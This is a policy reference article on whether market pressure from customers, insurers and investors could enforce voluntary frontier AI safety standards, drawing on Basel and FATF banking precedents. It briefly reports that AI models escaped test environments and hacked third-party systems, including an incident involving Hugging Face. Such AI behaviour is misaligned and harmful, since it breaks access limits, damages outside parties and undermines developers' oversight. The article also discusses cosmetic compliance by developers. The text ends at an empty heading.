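# Market discipline as a way to enforce voluntary AI safety standards

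## What market discipline is and which AI safety standards it might enforce

Market discipline is pressure on a firm from the customers, creditors, insurers and suppliers it depends on, who charge more, demand changes or withdraw when they see too much risk. Economists developed the idea mainly for banks and governments that borrow, where lenders usually apply the pressure by raising interest rates or declining to renew loans. Some writers on AI policy now ask whether similar pressure could work on frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models. Most of the safety standards these companies have accepted are voluntary, so no regulator can fine them for a breach. Business partners might still give the standards some force by penalising developers who ignore them.

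### The Basel standards

The usual precedent comes from banking. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision is a group of central banks and bank supervisors that meets in Basel, Switzerland. The central bank governors of the Group of Ten, a group of rich economies, set it up at the end of 1974, a few months after the German bank Herstatt collapsed and left American banks unpaid on currency trades. It now has 45 members from 28 jurisdictions. The Committee writes standards on how much capital a bank should hold. Capital is the shareholders' money that absorbs losses before depositors and lenders lose anything. Basel I (1988) set the minimum at 8% of a bank's assets, with riskier assets counting for more. Basel II followed in 2004, and Basel III in 2010, after the financial crisis. Basel III added rules on liquidity, the cash and easily sold assets a bank keeps in case many depositors leave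 at once.

The Basel Committee cannot make law. Its members agree on standards and undertake to write them into their own national rules, which each country's regulator then enforces on the banks it supervises. A German or Japanese bank with too little capital therefore faces legal penalties from its own supervisor. More than 100 jurisdictions have adopted the standards at least in part, including many outside the Committee that never promised to follow them.

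One explanation for this is commercial. Suppose a bank operates in a country that has ignored Basel. A rating agency, which grades borrowers by how likely they are to repay, gives the bank a lower grade because it holds less capital than its foreign peers, or because the agency cannot tell whether it does. Lenders who set their prices by the grade then charge the bank more. Its counterparties, such as the foreign banks that trade currencies with it or handle its payments abroad, ask for collateral or close the account. No law requires them to do any of this; they are protecting their own money. Whether lenders and rating agencies behaved this way on any scale is a separate, empirical question. Any such pressure also operated alongside supervisors who could inspect a bank's books and shut it down, and most AI safety standards have no such supervisor.

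### Noticing risk and acting on it

For market discipline to work, outsiders must notice that a firm has become riskier, and the firm must then change because of how they react. Bliss and Flannery (2000), in *Market Discipline in the Governance of U.S. Bank Holding Companies*, call these steps monitoring and influence, and criticize the banking literature for often failing to distinguish the two. For example, a business customer who reads a worrying safety report on an AI model but renews the contract on the same terms has monitored the developer without influencing it.

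Bliss and Flannery found plenty of earlier evidence that investors can judge a bank's current condition, but little that they influence its managers. To look for such influence, they checked whether movements in the share and bond prices of 107 American bank holding companies (companies that own banks) led managers to change course in later quarters. The data covered 761 bonds and ran from 1986 to early 1998. Some patterns fitted the theory, but overall they found no strong evidence that shareholders regularly influenced managers, and even less for bondholders. The clear cases of influence were extreme ones, such as the railway company Penn Central, which filed for bankruptcy when lenders refused to renew its short-term debt. A later paper, *Do stock markets discipline US bank holding companies*, however, presents evidence that bank managers do adjust important strategic choices after the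 stock market signals high risk or a low valuation. It seems fair to treat investors' monitoring of banks as well established and their influence on managers as contested.

In the same data, share and bond prices moved in opposite directions in 35% of the company-quarters, and in 45% once Bliss and Flannery subtracted the general movement of the market. One likely reason is that shareholders gain when a gamble pays off, while bondholders only get their money back. An AI developer's shareholders may likewise want a fast release that its insurer would prefer to delay, so commercial pressure does not necessarily push towards safety.

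Banking regulators also use the phrase "market discipline" in a narrower sense. In 1999 the Basel Committee proposed making it one of three "pillars" of bank regulation, on the theory that investors would restrain risky banks. Market discipline is therefore part of the Basel standard itself, whereas in the AI debate people hope it will enforce a standard that has few other means of enforcement.

### Lane's four conditions

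*Market Discipline* (Timothy Lane, 1993), published in the International Monetary Fund's research journal, gives four conditions for market forces to prevent a borrower from running up unsustainable debts: capital markets must be open, information on the borrower's existing debts must be readily available, there must be no expectation of a bailout, and the borrower must respond to market signals. All four have loose counterparts in AI.

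In open markets, lenders can take their money elsewhere, but a government that can force its own banks to buy its bonds escapes this pressure. The AI equivalents of these lenders are customers who can switch models, insurers who can refuse coverage, and investors who can sell. Ownership ties make it harder to leave. According to New Vision's *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?* (2026), Microsoft builds its own models and also holds stakes in both OpenAI and Anthropic. It would therefore damage its own investment if it dropped either developer over safety.

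The information that market discipline needs is harder to get for AI safety than for lending. A lender mostly wants to know the borrower's total debt. Nobody has a comparable figure for the danger an AI model poses, and much of what outsiders know comes from the developers. In 2026 Anthropic reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from test environments and entered third parties' systems without authorisation. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Meta and OpenAI disclosed similar testing incidents. Customers could react to these incidents because the companies published them.

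The bailout condition exists because a lender who expects the state to repay has little reason to study the borrower. An AI developer's rescuer could also be another company. Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025), in *AI Governance through Markets*, observe that large firms, notably cloud providers, often absorb the risks of start-ups through big purchase commitments and favourable prices. They also note that AI providers have tried to keep up sales by offering customers unlimited indemnities, which are promises in a contract to pay the customer's losses from a named cause. A customer with such a promise, like a depositor with a state guarantee, has less reason to be watchful. Governments might also rescue a developer they considered vital to national security, though this is speculation.

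For market discipline to produce a response, managers have to care about the signal and be able to act on it. They do not always act on warnings from inside the company. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Those warnings carried no financial penalty. Executives might find a lost contract harder to ignore, and the case for market discipline depends on that.

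Even when all four conditions hold, market discipline can come too late. The IMF notes that lenders sometimes keep financing unsustainable policies for too long and can then pull back sharply. The equivalent for AI would be a developer whose customers ignore safety for years and then leave all at once after an accident.

### A rough test

A single inequality can hold most of this. It is this reference's own simplification, and no empirical study stands behind it. A developer complies with a standard for commercial reasons when

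p × s × V > C

Here p is the chance that outsiders notice a breach, s is the share of the developer's business held by parties who would act on the breach, V is the value of that business, and C is the cost of complying. V and C should cover the same period. Profit is a better measure of V than revenue, since the developer no longer pays to serve customers who leave.

Suppose a developer's business is worth $10 billion a year. Customers who account for a fifth of that business would leave if they learned that the developer had broken a safety standard, and outsiders have a 50% chance of noticing. The expected loss from ignoring the standard is 0.5 × 0.2 × $10 billion, or $1 billion. If compliance costs $400 million, the developer complies. If the chance of detection fell below 20% and nothing else changed, the expected loss would be less than the cost of compliance, and the developer would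 stop complying.

Because the terms are multiplied, market discipline has no effect if customers never learn of a breach, and even excellent auditing achieves nothing if no customer would leave over one. General public concern does not count towards s either. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reported that about 73% of respondents to a September 2026 Reuters/Ipsos poll worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm to society. But respondents who don't buy from, fund or supply a developer have nothing to withdraw.

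C can be much larger than the payroll of a safety team. If a standard obliges a developer to hold back a model while rivals release theirs, C includes the lost sales, which for a frontier developer may far exceed the rest of C. A developer can also lower p, which is cheaper than paying C. It can meet the letter of a standard while avoiding its purpose (cosmetic compliance) and hope that nobody looks closely.

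The inequality has no term for the harm itself. It gives the same result for a model that is harmless to bystanders and one that is very dangerous to them, unless the danger changes what customers, insurers or investors do.

### The standards on offer in December 2026

Four standards are the main candidates for this kind of enforcement. Two are international, one covers the European Union and one is American.

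| Standard | Reach | What a company undertakes | Legal position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI Safety Commitments (Seoul, May 2024) | International | Publish a safety framework, set thresholds for intolerable risk, and withhold a model if it cannot keep the risk below them | Voluntary, no penalty |
| ISO/IEC 42001 (December 2023) | International | Run a management system for AI, with policies, risk assessments and internal reviews | Voluntary; a certifier can withdraw the certificate |
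| EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (July 2025) | Regional: the EU, including foreign companies that offer models there | Document models, follow a copyright policy and, for the most capable models, assess and reduce systemic risks | Voluntary to sign, but it rests on a binding law |
| White House Accord on Super Intelligence (September 2026) | National: United States | Set up internal controls, an internal checking team, an external auditor and a board committee | Voluntary, no penalty |

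Sixteen companies, including Zhipu AI of China and G42 of the United Arab Emirates, made the Seoul commitments at a summit hosted by South Korea and the United Kingdom. Of the four, these commitments reach most widely across rival countries. Their central promise, to withhold a model that is too dangerous, is also the most demanding. But each company writes its own thresholds, so an outsider has to use the developer's own definitions to show a breach.

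The International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission publish ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for how organisations manage AI. Any organisation that builds or uses AI can pay an accredited body to certify that it meets the standard, and a buyer can check for the certificate in minutes. But a company that manages AI well enough to be certified can still release a dangerous model.

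The EU Code is the least pure case of market discipline, because fear of fines explains why a developer follows it at least as well as pressure from customers does. Developers who sign the Code get a straightforward way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, while those who refuse, as Meta did in July 2025, must show it by other means. The Act allows fines on providers of general-purpose models of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and set August 2026 as the date from which the European Commission could impose them.

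The White House Accord is the newest of the four standards and probably the best test of market discipline, because almost nothing else would enforce it. President Trump and six technology executives signed it on 29 September 2026. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) lists the executives as Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk of xAI. Later reports name SpaceX instead of xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) first reported that Zuckerberg began thinking about the pact at a state dinner the week before. He then circulated a draft before the lunch where the executives agreed to it, according to *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*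 (Stan, 2026). Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the lunch, but their companies did not sign.

The text runs to fewer than 400 words and describes four layers of control. Each company is to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and to ensure that the models do not hack into other systems in unintended ways. An internal team checks that the controls work, and an independent external auditor or evaluator checks them again. A committee of independent directors receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems they identify. In Mascellino's account, the auditor's findings go to the company's board, and no layer sends them to customers, insurers or investors. This keeps p low unless companies choose to publish the findings.

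The Accord originally had no dates, but on 3 December 2026 the six companies agreed to deadlines with the administration's AI task force, according to Stan (2026), *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire its external auditor and announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and will "aim" to hold a board committee meeting to review its compliance, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The minimum standards are also internal to each company, so a customer who wanted to hold all six to the same standard would have to write it.

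No one has announced a penalty for breaking the Accord. Trump called it "morally binding", and its last paragraph leaves open the possibility that the steps will later become law. Eric Barbry, a French lawyer quoted in New Vision, asked who would punish a company that failed to comply, but thought that firms could not simply ignore such codes while calls for regulation were growing. Musk described the arrangement as the companies "grading each other's homework". Ordinary lawsuits remain possible. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that OpenAI faces a class action over an incident in which its models hacked the AI company Hugging Face.

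David Sacks, an investor and Trump's former AI czar, called the White House meeting "the Bretton Woods of Super Intelligence". That overstates the Accord, which is an understanding between one government and six companies. The 1944 Bretton Woods conference brought together 44 countries and produced treaties that founded the IMF and the World Bank. The Basel banking standards are a closer comparison, but bank supervisors write those standards and enforce them in their own countries, whereas a chief executive drafted the Accord and its signatories police themselves.

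Outsiders can penalise a breach of a standard only if they can read the standard. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that the White House met the leading developers in early August 2026 and settled on an earlier voluntary framework for frontier models. The government kept the framework's rulebook private, which annoyed smaller AI companies. Customers and insurers cannot put a secret rule into a contract, so any effect the framework has will come through the government.

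### The optimistic case

Tomei and colleagues make the fullest argument that commercial pressure could do much to enforce AI safety standards, through four mechanisms. Insurance spreads risk and puts a price on it. Auditing reveals information that a developer would otherwise keep private. Procurement standards allow large buyers to make good practice a condition of their contracts. Investors' due diligence, the checks they make before investing, directs capital towards firms that look less risky. A developer that reduces its risk should then get cheaper insurance, more contracts and easier funding, and its competitors should copy it.

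They express the incentive with a standard formula for risk-adjusted value:

RAV = E(X) − λ × σ(X)

E(X) is the return an investor or buyer expects from an AI project, σ(X) measures how widely the outcome might vary, and λ measures how much that investor or buyer dislikes uncertainty. If a hypothetical project has an expected return of $100 million and a σ(X) of $20 million, an investor with a λ of 0.5 would value it at $90 million. If credible safety evidence halved σ(X), the value would rise to $95 million. The evidence would therefore be worth $5 million to the seller, which would give the developer a commercial reason to produce it.

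All four levers depend on what outsiders know, so Tomei and colleagues make standardised disclosure the basis for all of them. They want developers to report information such as the results of adversarial testing and the computing power they use for safety work, in a common format that lets non-specialists compare the reports. In their model, λ varies with the information gap between developers and outsiders, and the effect can run in either direction. Poor information may make investors more cautious, or it may make them bolder, as in a boom. In the second case, a developer gains from secrecy and has no commercial reason to end it.

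They estimate that redirecting 1% of the money in hedge funds, private equity, sovereign wealth funds and American pension funds would raise about $330 billion for responsible AI. The philanthropic funder Open Philanthropy spent $46 million on AI safety in 2023. They concede that the two sums are not comparable. The larger one measures how much money exists, which is little evidence of whether its managers would move it for safety.

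The case studies are weaker support than the theory. Each lever gets only one, and none concerns an AI developer. Owners of commercial buildings fitted new roofs and made other improvements when insurers raised premiums, but a building's owner suffers directly when the roof fails. Zoom brought in outside security firms and strengthened its encryption after public scrutiny during the pandemic. NASA, a government buyer, raised reliability across its suppliers through strict purchasing rules for the Apollo programme. BP paid $65 billion in clean-up costs and legal settlements after the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010 and lost 55% of its market value. Tomei and colleagues credit investors with pushing the company towards better safety and $5 billion a year of spending on renewable energy. That pressure came after the disaster, when courts and regulators had already made BP liable for much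 of the damage. It also proved reversible. In February 2025, BP cut its planned spending on low-carbon energy by more than $5 billion a year as shareholders pressed for higher returns.

Tomei and colleagues do not claim that market forces alone can protect society. One limit is that E(X) in their formula covers the private return to the investor or buyer and leaves out harm to anyone else unless someone deliberately adds it.

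## What happened to banks and countries that ignored financial standards

According to *The dark side of implementing basel capital requirements* (Gurrea-Martinez and Remolina, 2019), many countries raised their banks' capital requirements partly because they feared that ignoring the Basel Committee would damage confidence in their financial systems. If that fear was well founded, banks in countries that ignored the committee should have paid more to borrow or lost business abroad. Much of the research examines why countries adopted the standards, which is at best indirect evidence of whether this happened. Fewer studies measure what lenders charged.

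### Fear of foreign regulators

South Korea and Taiwan adopted the 1988 Basel Accord, although they had no part in writing it and nobody forced them to adopt it. Chey (2007), in *Do markets enhance convergence on international standards?*, argues that they did so mainly because their regulators feared that foreign authorities would close their markets to banks that did not comply. A Korean bank that wants to open in New York needs a licence from American regulators, and it cannot overcome a refusal by offering bondholders a higher interest rate.

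The fear was reasonable, because the Federal Reserve may license a foreign bank only if its home authorities supervise the whole group comprehensively and the bank is well capitalised, and EU members may restrict access for banks from countries whose rules fall short of the EU's. *Financial convergence in the financial periphery* (Jones and Zeitz, 2019) explains that neither the US nor the EU made Basel a formal condition of entry, but that US and European regulators used the Basel standards as their common yardstick in the 2000s.

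Investors probably played some part too. Jones and Zeitz cite later work by Chey as evidence that East Asian regulators also expected Basel I to help their banks borrow abroad. Regulators' beliefs about investors are weaker evidence than what investors did. Outside pressure helped get the standard adopted, but Chey also found that banks in South Korea and Taiwan complied because their own regulators enforced it.

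### How cosmetic compliance worked

The record looks worse when judged by whether banks really held the capital they reported. Chey's doctoral thesis, *Compliance with international regulatory regimes* (2006), covers Japan, South Korea and Taiwan from 1988 to 2003. All three formally complied for most of the period, but Japan's compliance was cosmetic throughout. Taiwan came close to meeting the accord's purpose only in the early 1990s, and South Korea only in the years after its 1997 financial crisis.

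Market pressure helped produce compliance on paper, but not real compliance, which required national authorities to want stronger banks and be able to enforce the rules. Taiwan's regulator adopted the accord to strengthen its banks, and its early results were better than those of Japan or South Korea. From the mid-1990s, domestic politics weakened the regulator's ability to enforce the rules, and compliance in Taiwan became cosmetic too.

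A simplified example shows how a bank can meet the minimum without being safe. Suppose it has $100 million of loans, all counted at full weight, and $8 million of capital, exactly the 8% minimum. Borrowers then stop repaying $5 million. Writing off that amount leaves $3 million of capital against $95 million of loans, a ratio of about 3.2%. If the regulator lets the bank keep treating the bad loans as sound, the published ratio stays at 8%.

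Japanese regulators were slow to make banks recognise bad loans in the 1990s. They also let banks count deferred tax assets as capital. These are future tax savings from past losses, and they are worthless to a bank that never returns to profit. In May 2003 the auditors of Resona, one of Japan's largest banking groups, refused to let it count as much of this capital as it wanted. Its capital ratio fell to about 2%, roughly half the minimum for a domestic bank, and the government put in almost ¥2 trillion. Until the auditors objected, investors who relied on the published ratio had little way of knowing how weak the bank was.

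Newer rules invite similar behaviour. Basel III's liquidity coverage ratio (LCR) requires a bank to hold enough easily sold assets to survive 30 days of stress, so money that the bank must repay on day 31 does not count against it. *LCR optimization by banks* (Blatter and Molleyres, 2025) studied changes in Switzerland's liquidity requirements and found that banks reduced their reliance on short-term funding, as the rule intended, but also took steps to improve the ratio itself.

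### Partial adoption outside the Committee

Most countries outside the Basel Committee did not adopt all of its standards, which suggests that markets did not punish every departure from them. Jones and Zeitz (2017), in *The Limits of Globalizing Basel Banking Standards*, used surveys of bank regulators to measure adoption in 100 jurisdictions. By 2015, 71 had adopted at least one of the ten components of Basel II, but the average was 3.52, and 15 had adopted eight or more. For Basel III, then much newer, the average was 1.34 components out of eight. These figures may be too high because the surveys were voluntary and nobody independently verified the answers. They also count formal rules, which banks may not follow.

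Jones and Zeitz attribute much of this to cost and poor fit. The most complex parts of Basel II let banks calculate risk with their own models, and supervisors need scarce expertise to check those models. Only 19 jurisdictions allowed banks to use them. Other parts are designed for countries with credit rating agencies and deep capital markets. Belize reported that it was not adopting Basel II because the IMF had directly advised against it. A lender who understood this would have had little reason to charge a Belizean bank more because of that decision.

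In their 2019 paper, Jones and Zeitz tested which foreign connections went with fuller adoption. A simplified version of their model is:

y(i) = α + ρ × Σ w(i,j) y(j) + β × x(i) + error

Here y(i) is the number of Basel II components that country i has adopted, and w(i,j) is the weight of its connection to country j. The weights add up to one, so the sum is the average adoption among the countries i has ties to. The coefficient ρ measures how closely a country follows that average. The term x(i) stands for other influences, such as the size of the financial sector and recent IMF programmes. The average is 2 for a country with five ties to countries that have each adopted two components, and 10 for a country whose only tie is to a full adopter.

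They estimated this for four kinds of banking tie, with trade links as a check. In the 2008 data, an extra component of Basel II in the places where a country's banks operated was associated with 0.57 more at home. An extra component among fellow members of supervisors' professional networks was associated with 1.09 more. Once the model included every kind of tie, the presence of foreign banks at home made no significant difference. Neither did competition for investors, which they measured by whether two countries had the same sovereign credit rating.

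By 2013 the Committee had expanded, and the countries still outside it were mostly smaller economies. Among these, competition for capital was the only tie between countries that was significantly associated with adoption. Three more components adopted by a country's competitors were associated with 0.83 more adopted at home.

The 2008 result fits Chey's account of banks that need permission to operate abroad, although it weakened when Jones and Zeitz used a different type of model on a different set of countries. They attribute this to the change of sample. The 2013 result gives investors a larger role, but it shows regulators matching what countries with the same credit rating did, and it does not measure what investors charged countries that lagged behind.

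Rating agencies sometimes commented on the gap. Fitch observed that Colombia, which had not fully aligned its rules with Basel III, trailed international peers with more conservative standards. This is monitoring in Bliss and Flannery's sense. It would count as influence only if it had raised Colombian banks' costs or changed their regulator's mind.

### When the United States and the EU fell short

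Small countries may worry about losing access to financial markets in New York or Frankfurt, but the United States and the EU control those markets, and both have departed from standards they helped write. The United States was the main promoter of Basel II but had not implemented it when the financial crisis began. The EU agreed to Basel III but did not implement all of it.

*The Politics of State Compliance with International 'Soft Law' in Finance* (Quaglia, 2019) explains both cases by domestic politics. Large international banks have good access to the regulators who negotiate in Basel. Mainly domestic banks, and the companies that borrow from them, have more influence over the politicians who later turn the agreement into law.

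In December 2014 the Basel Committee graded the EU "materially non-compliant" with Basel III, the second-worst of four grades. The United States was "largely compliant", and all seven other jurisdictions assessed by then had received the top grade. Nicolas Véron, an economist at the think tank Bruegel, describes the assessment in the World Economic Forum's *Why Europe should comply with new banking rules*. Of the 14 components assessed, the EU did worst on the risks banks face from the other party to a derivatives trade, because its law exempted many trades with companies and public bodies from a capital charge. It also let banks hold less capital against loans to small firms and gave them more leeway to treat government debt as riskless.

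There is little sign that this hurt the EU's banks. Investors could not easily have priced it in because, as Véron points out, they could not see how much lower each bank's capital ratio would be under the full Basel rules. Other changes would also have hidden any effect. The European Central Bank had taken over supervision of the euro area's largest banks only a month before the grade was published, and lenders were still adjusting to the euro area's debt crisis.

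The politicians did not act as though markets were forcing them to comply. Leaders of the main groups in the European Parliament attacked the Committee as illegitimate. When the EU rewrote its capital rules in 2024, it kept both the discount for small-business loans and the exemption for derivatives. Perhaps markets penalized the banks too little to outweigh the benefits, or not at all. Apart from weaker trust in European banks, the harms Véron stresses are diplomatic, above all a loss of influence over the next set of standards.

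### What lenders rewarded

The clearest evidence that markets reward adherence to standards comes from government borrowing, and it concerns openness more than rules on how much capital banks should hold. *The Link Between Adherence to International Standards of Good Practice* (Tiffin, Mulder and Christofides, 2003) compared emerging economies' adherence to a broad range of standards with their credit ratings and their spreads, the interest a government pays above the rate on US government debt. It found that standards mattered for both. Accounting standards, property rights and the publication of economic data were especially important for spreads, while accounting and corruption were especially important for ratings.

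Such a correlation may not show the effect of publishing data, because well-run countries tend both to publish good data and to repay their debts. *Does Transparency Pay?* (Glennerster and Shin, 2008) addresses this problem by using the timing of a change in IMF policy. In 1999 the IMF began to let governments publish its previously confidential reports on their economies. The reports already followed a roughly annual timetable, so the date of each country's first chance to publish was unrelated to recent events there. Colombia's came in December 1999 and Poland's in March 2000, because the IMF had discussed Colombia before Poland a year earlier.

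Glennerster and Shin used this timetable, together with fixed characteristics that made a country more or less likely to publish, to predict when each of 23 emerging economies would become more open between January 1999 and June 2002. The steps they studied were publishing the IMF's economic reports, publishing assessments against international standards (including those for bank supervision), and committing to release better statistics. Spreads fell by 11% on average when countries took these steps. A government that had been paying five percentage points above the American rate would have paid about 4.45 points above it, saving $55 million a year on $10 billion of new debt.

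The gains were larger for countries that had been more secretive and for those with small debt markets, where private lenders have less reason to do their own research. This is good evidence that lenders reward disclosure, but it doesn't show that they reward compliance, because a country could publish an unflattering report on its banks and still count as more transparent.

Research on banks has had similar results. The Basel Core Principles are separate standards for supervising banks, and the IMF and World Bank assess countries against them. *Banking on the principles* (Demirguc-Kunt, Detragiache and Tressel, 2008) found that the rating agency Moody's gave banks higher financial strength ratings in countries that complied with the principles on providing information. Compliance with the other principles made no robust difference.

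Moody's may have been right to ignore the rest. Demirguc-Kunt and Detragiache (2011), in *Basel Core Principles and bank soundness*, looked at more than 3,000 banks in 86 countries and measured how safe each one was by its Z-score:

Z = (return on assets + capital ÷ assets) ÷ standard deviation of return on assets

The score measures how far a bank's profits would have to fall to wipe out its capital, as a multiple of how much those profits typically vary. A bank that earns 1% on its assets, holds 9% capital and has profits that typically vary by 2 percentage points scores 5. The score had no robust link to compliance with the Core Principles, either overall or for any part of them. If meeting a standard does not make a bank safer, an alert lender has no reason to charge that bank less interest, so the lack of a reward is weak evidence about whether market discipline works.

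More recent evidence suggests that lenders do reward banks when a rule changes how they behave. *Liquidity regulation and bank funding costs* (Aldasoro, Doerr and Zhou, 2026) examines what American money market funds charged banks between February 2011 and December 2015, as Basel III's liquidity rule came in. It compares banks that started far short of the requirement, and so had to improve most, with banks that started closer to it. Each standard deviation of initial shortfall went with an 8% fall in borrowing costs, or about 2.5 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point). The paper uses data on individual loans to compare how the same fund treated different banks.

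The average bank in the sample borrowed $22.1 billion from these funds, so a discount of 2.5 basis points would save it roughly $5.5 million a year. The saving on all its wholesale borrowing could be several times larger, but that is still modest for a big bank. Lenders also gave the discount to banks that a binding rule had forced to become safer, so it is weak evidence that lenders could get a bank to follow a voluntary standard.

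### How expected bailouts weaken the signal

Lane's condition that nobody should expect a bailout matters a great deal for the largest banks. *The End of Market Discipline?* (Acharya, Anginer and Warburton, 2016) studied unsecured American bonds traded between 1990 and 2012. It measured risk by distance to default, which is how far the value of a firm's assets exceeds its debts, adjusted for how much that value fluctuates. The table shows how many basis points a firm's spread fell when its distance to default increased by one standard deviation.

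| Size of firm | Financial firms | Other firms |
|---|---|---|
| Middling (50th to 60th percentile) | 105 | 56 |
| Largest tenth | 21 | 49 |

Lenders rewarded a mid-sized financial firm five times as much as one of the largest for the same improvement in safety. Size made little difference outside finance, so the gap is unlikely to reflect a general advantage of size. The most likely explanation is that bondholders expected the government to rescue the largest banks. After Lehman Brothers collapsed in 2008 without a rescue, large institutions' spreads rose more than those of small ones and became more sensitive to risk. Government rescue programmes had the opposite effect.

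In testimony to the US Senate, Anginer (2014) estimated that the resulting saving for large institutions averaged about 30 basis points a year from 1990 to 2012, worth about $30 billion annually. That is far more than the 2.5 basis points banks gained from better liquidity, though the two figures cover different debts and periods.

Policy can reduce this effect. In a later version of the paper, Acharya, Anginer and Warburton (2022) extended the data to 2020 and no longer found a difference by size after 2012. They read this as a sign that the Dodd-Frank Act, the main American reform after the crisis, and related measures had strengthened market discipline. In *The Decline of Too Big to Fail*, Berndt, Duffie and Zhu (2025) estimate that the biggest American banks pay roughly 170% more for wholesale debt than before the crisis, after allowing for their risk of insolvency. Yet lenders still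 expect help. According to the American Economic Association, the model behind that estimate implies an average bailout probability of about 87%.

### A short list with large effects

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) is a more encouraging precedent. The G7 set it up in 1989 to write standards against money laundering, and it later added terrorist financing. Like the Basel Committee, it cannot make law, but three times a year it names countries with weak controls. In October 2025 its "black list" of the most serious cases was North Korea, Iran and Myanmar. Its "grey list" had about 20 countries that had promised to fix specific weaknesses while the FATF monitored them.

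The political scientist Julia Morse argues in *The Bankers' Blacklist* (2022) that banks do much of the enforcement. They treat the FATF's list as a measure of risk, so they question customers in listed countries more, delay payments or close accounts. The government then changes its laws to get off the list. Her earlier statistical work found that listed countries criminalized terrorist financing to the FATF's standard faster than other countries did.

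The economic effects appear to be large. In the IMF working paper *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (2021), Kida and Paetzold studied 89 emerging and developing economies from 2000 to 2017. They used machine learning to choose which of many economic variables to control for, and estimated that capital inflows fell by 7.6% of GDP on average after grey-listing. For an economy of $50 billion, that is $3.8 billion. The estimate may be too high, because countries with weak controls often have other troubles that drive investors away and the control variables may not capture them all, but even a much smaller effect would concern a finance minister.

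The FATF's rulebook is long, with 40 recommendations and detailed notes on each, but few bankers need to read it because assessors have already reduced it to whether a country is on the list. In the previous section's rough test, this puts p, the chance that outsiders notice a breach, close to 1. By contrast, the Basel Committee graded the EU separately on 14 components, and an investor who studied all 14 grades still could not work out any bank's true capital ratio.

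A list also raises s, the share of business held by parties who will act. Every bank learns of a listing on the same day, so each can expect others to tighten their checks too. A large bank usually earns little in a listed country, so it loses little by leaving. Staying can be expensive. In 2012, HSBC agreed to pay American authorities $1.9 billion over failures in its anti-money-laundering controls.

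Banks react to the list partly because their own regulators punish carelessness about dirty money, as that fine suggests. Many countries' laws also require extra checks on customers from places the FATF considers high-risk. Jones and Zeitz found little evidence that states press one another to harmonise financial rules, but they single out the FATF's standards as the exception. The lists therefore combine market pressure with a good deal of state power.

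Market penalties are also indiscriminate. Banks may stop serving a whole country to avoid checking its customers, which hurts migrants who send money home and firms that have done nothing wrong. No G7 country has ever been on the Financial Action Task Force's grey list, so grey-listing is largely untested on economies too important for banks to leave.

### What AI policy can borrow

The financial record gives some support to the idea that firms will adopt a standard when someone can otherwise shut them out of a market they need, but not to the stronger version of the analogy, in which lenders and rating agencies made banks follow Basel. For an AI developer, a government buyer, a cloud provider or a regulator in a large foreign market might have that power. An investor who asks for a slightly higher return has much less influence.

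The rewards for openness are also real, but they are small compared with what the most demanding AI standards could cost. Savings on the scale that Glennerster and Shin or Aldasoro and colleagues found might pay for an external audit or a better safety report, but would be unlikely to persuade a frontier developer to hold back a profitable model for six months. A developer would probably gain even less from looking safe if its lenders expect a government or a richer partner to rescue it.

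The FATF's method seems the most promising to copy, at least for commitments that are clearly either met or missed, such as the White House Accord's promise to hire an external auditor. Customers and insurers could easily use a public list of companies that had missed the deadline. They would need to trust its publisher, and the list would work better if they were penalized for ignoring it, as banks are. No AI body yet has that trust and backing.

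The Japanese experience suggests choosing the listed facts with care, because a fact can be easy to check and still be a poor measure of safety. A customer could quickly confirm that a developer had hired an auditor, just as an investor in the late 1990s could confirm that a Japanese bank reported a capital ratio above 8%.

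## How outsiders can tell whether a developer meets a standard

A customer or insurer can penalise a developer for breaking a standard only if it learns of the breach. Lenders to banks could start from a published capital ratio, although Japanese banks' ratios proved unreliable. A hospital choosing between two AI models has no equivalent figure, and it cannot inspect a training run or read the minutes of the meeting where executives approved a release.

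This ignorance favours careless developers. Any developer can say it takes safety seriously, but a careful one also has to spend money on safety. If buyers cannot tell the two apart, they have no reason to pay the careful developer more, and its spending puts it at a disadvantage. Economists call this adverse selection. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues expect it in AI unless outsiders get better evidence (*Frontier AI Auditing*, 2026).

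Outsiders currently have five main kinds of evidence to go on. The general name for evidence from audits, certificates, tests and ratings is assurance.

| Evidence | What someone inspects | Who inspects it, and with what access | How often | Who pays | A bad result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own report | Whatever the developer selects, usually a new model's abilities and safeguards | Its own staff, with full access | Usually at each major release | The developer | The developer admits that a model has crossed a risk threshold |
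| Third-party audit | Safety claims, systems and practices | Outside specialists, with the access the developer grants | Mostly one-off so far | The developer, donors or both | The auditor disputes a claim or will not support it |
| Management-system certificate | Policies, records and procedures | An accredited certifier, through documents and interviews | Yearly checks, renewal every three years | The company that wants the certificate | The certifier demands corrections, or suspends or withdraws the certificate |
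| Public test | A released model's behaviour on set tasks | A testing firm or government body, often with an ordinary user's access | As new models appear | The tester, a sponsor or a government | A high failure rate |
| Published rating | Mainly public documents | Experts chosen by the rating organisation, with little or no inside access | Twice a year for the best-known rating | Mainly donors | A low grade |

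### Developers' reports and certificates

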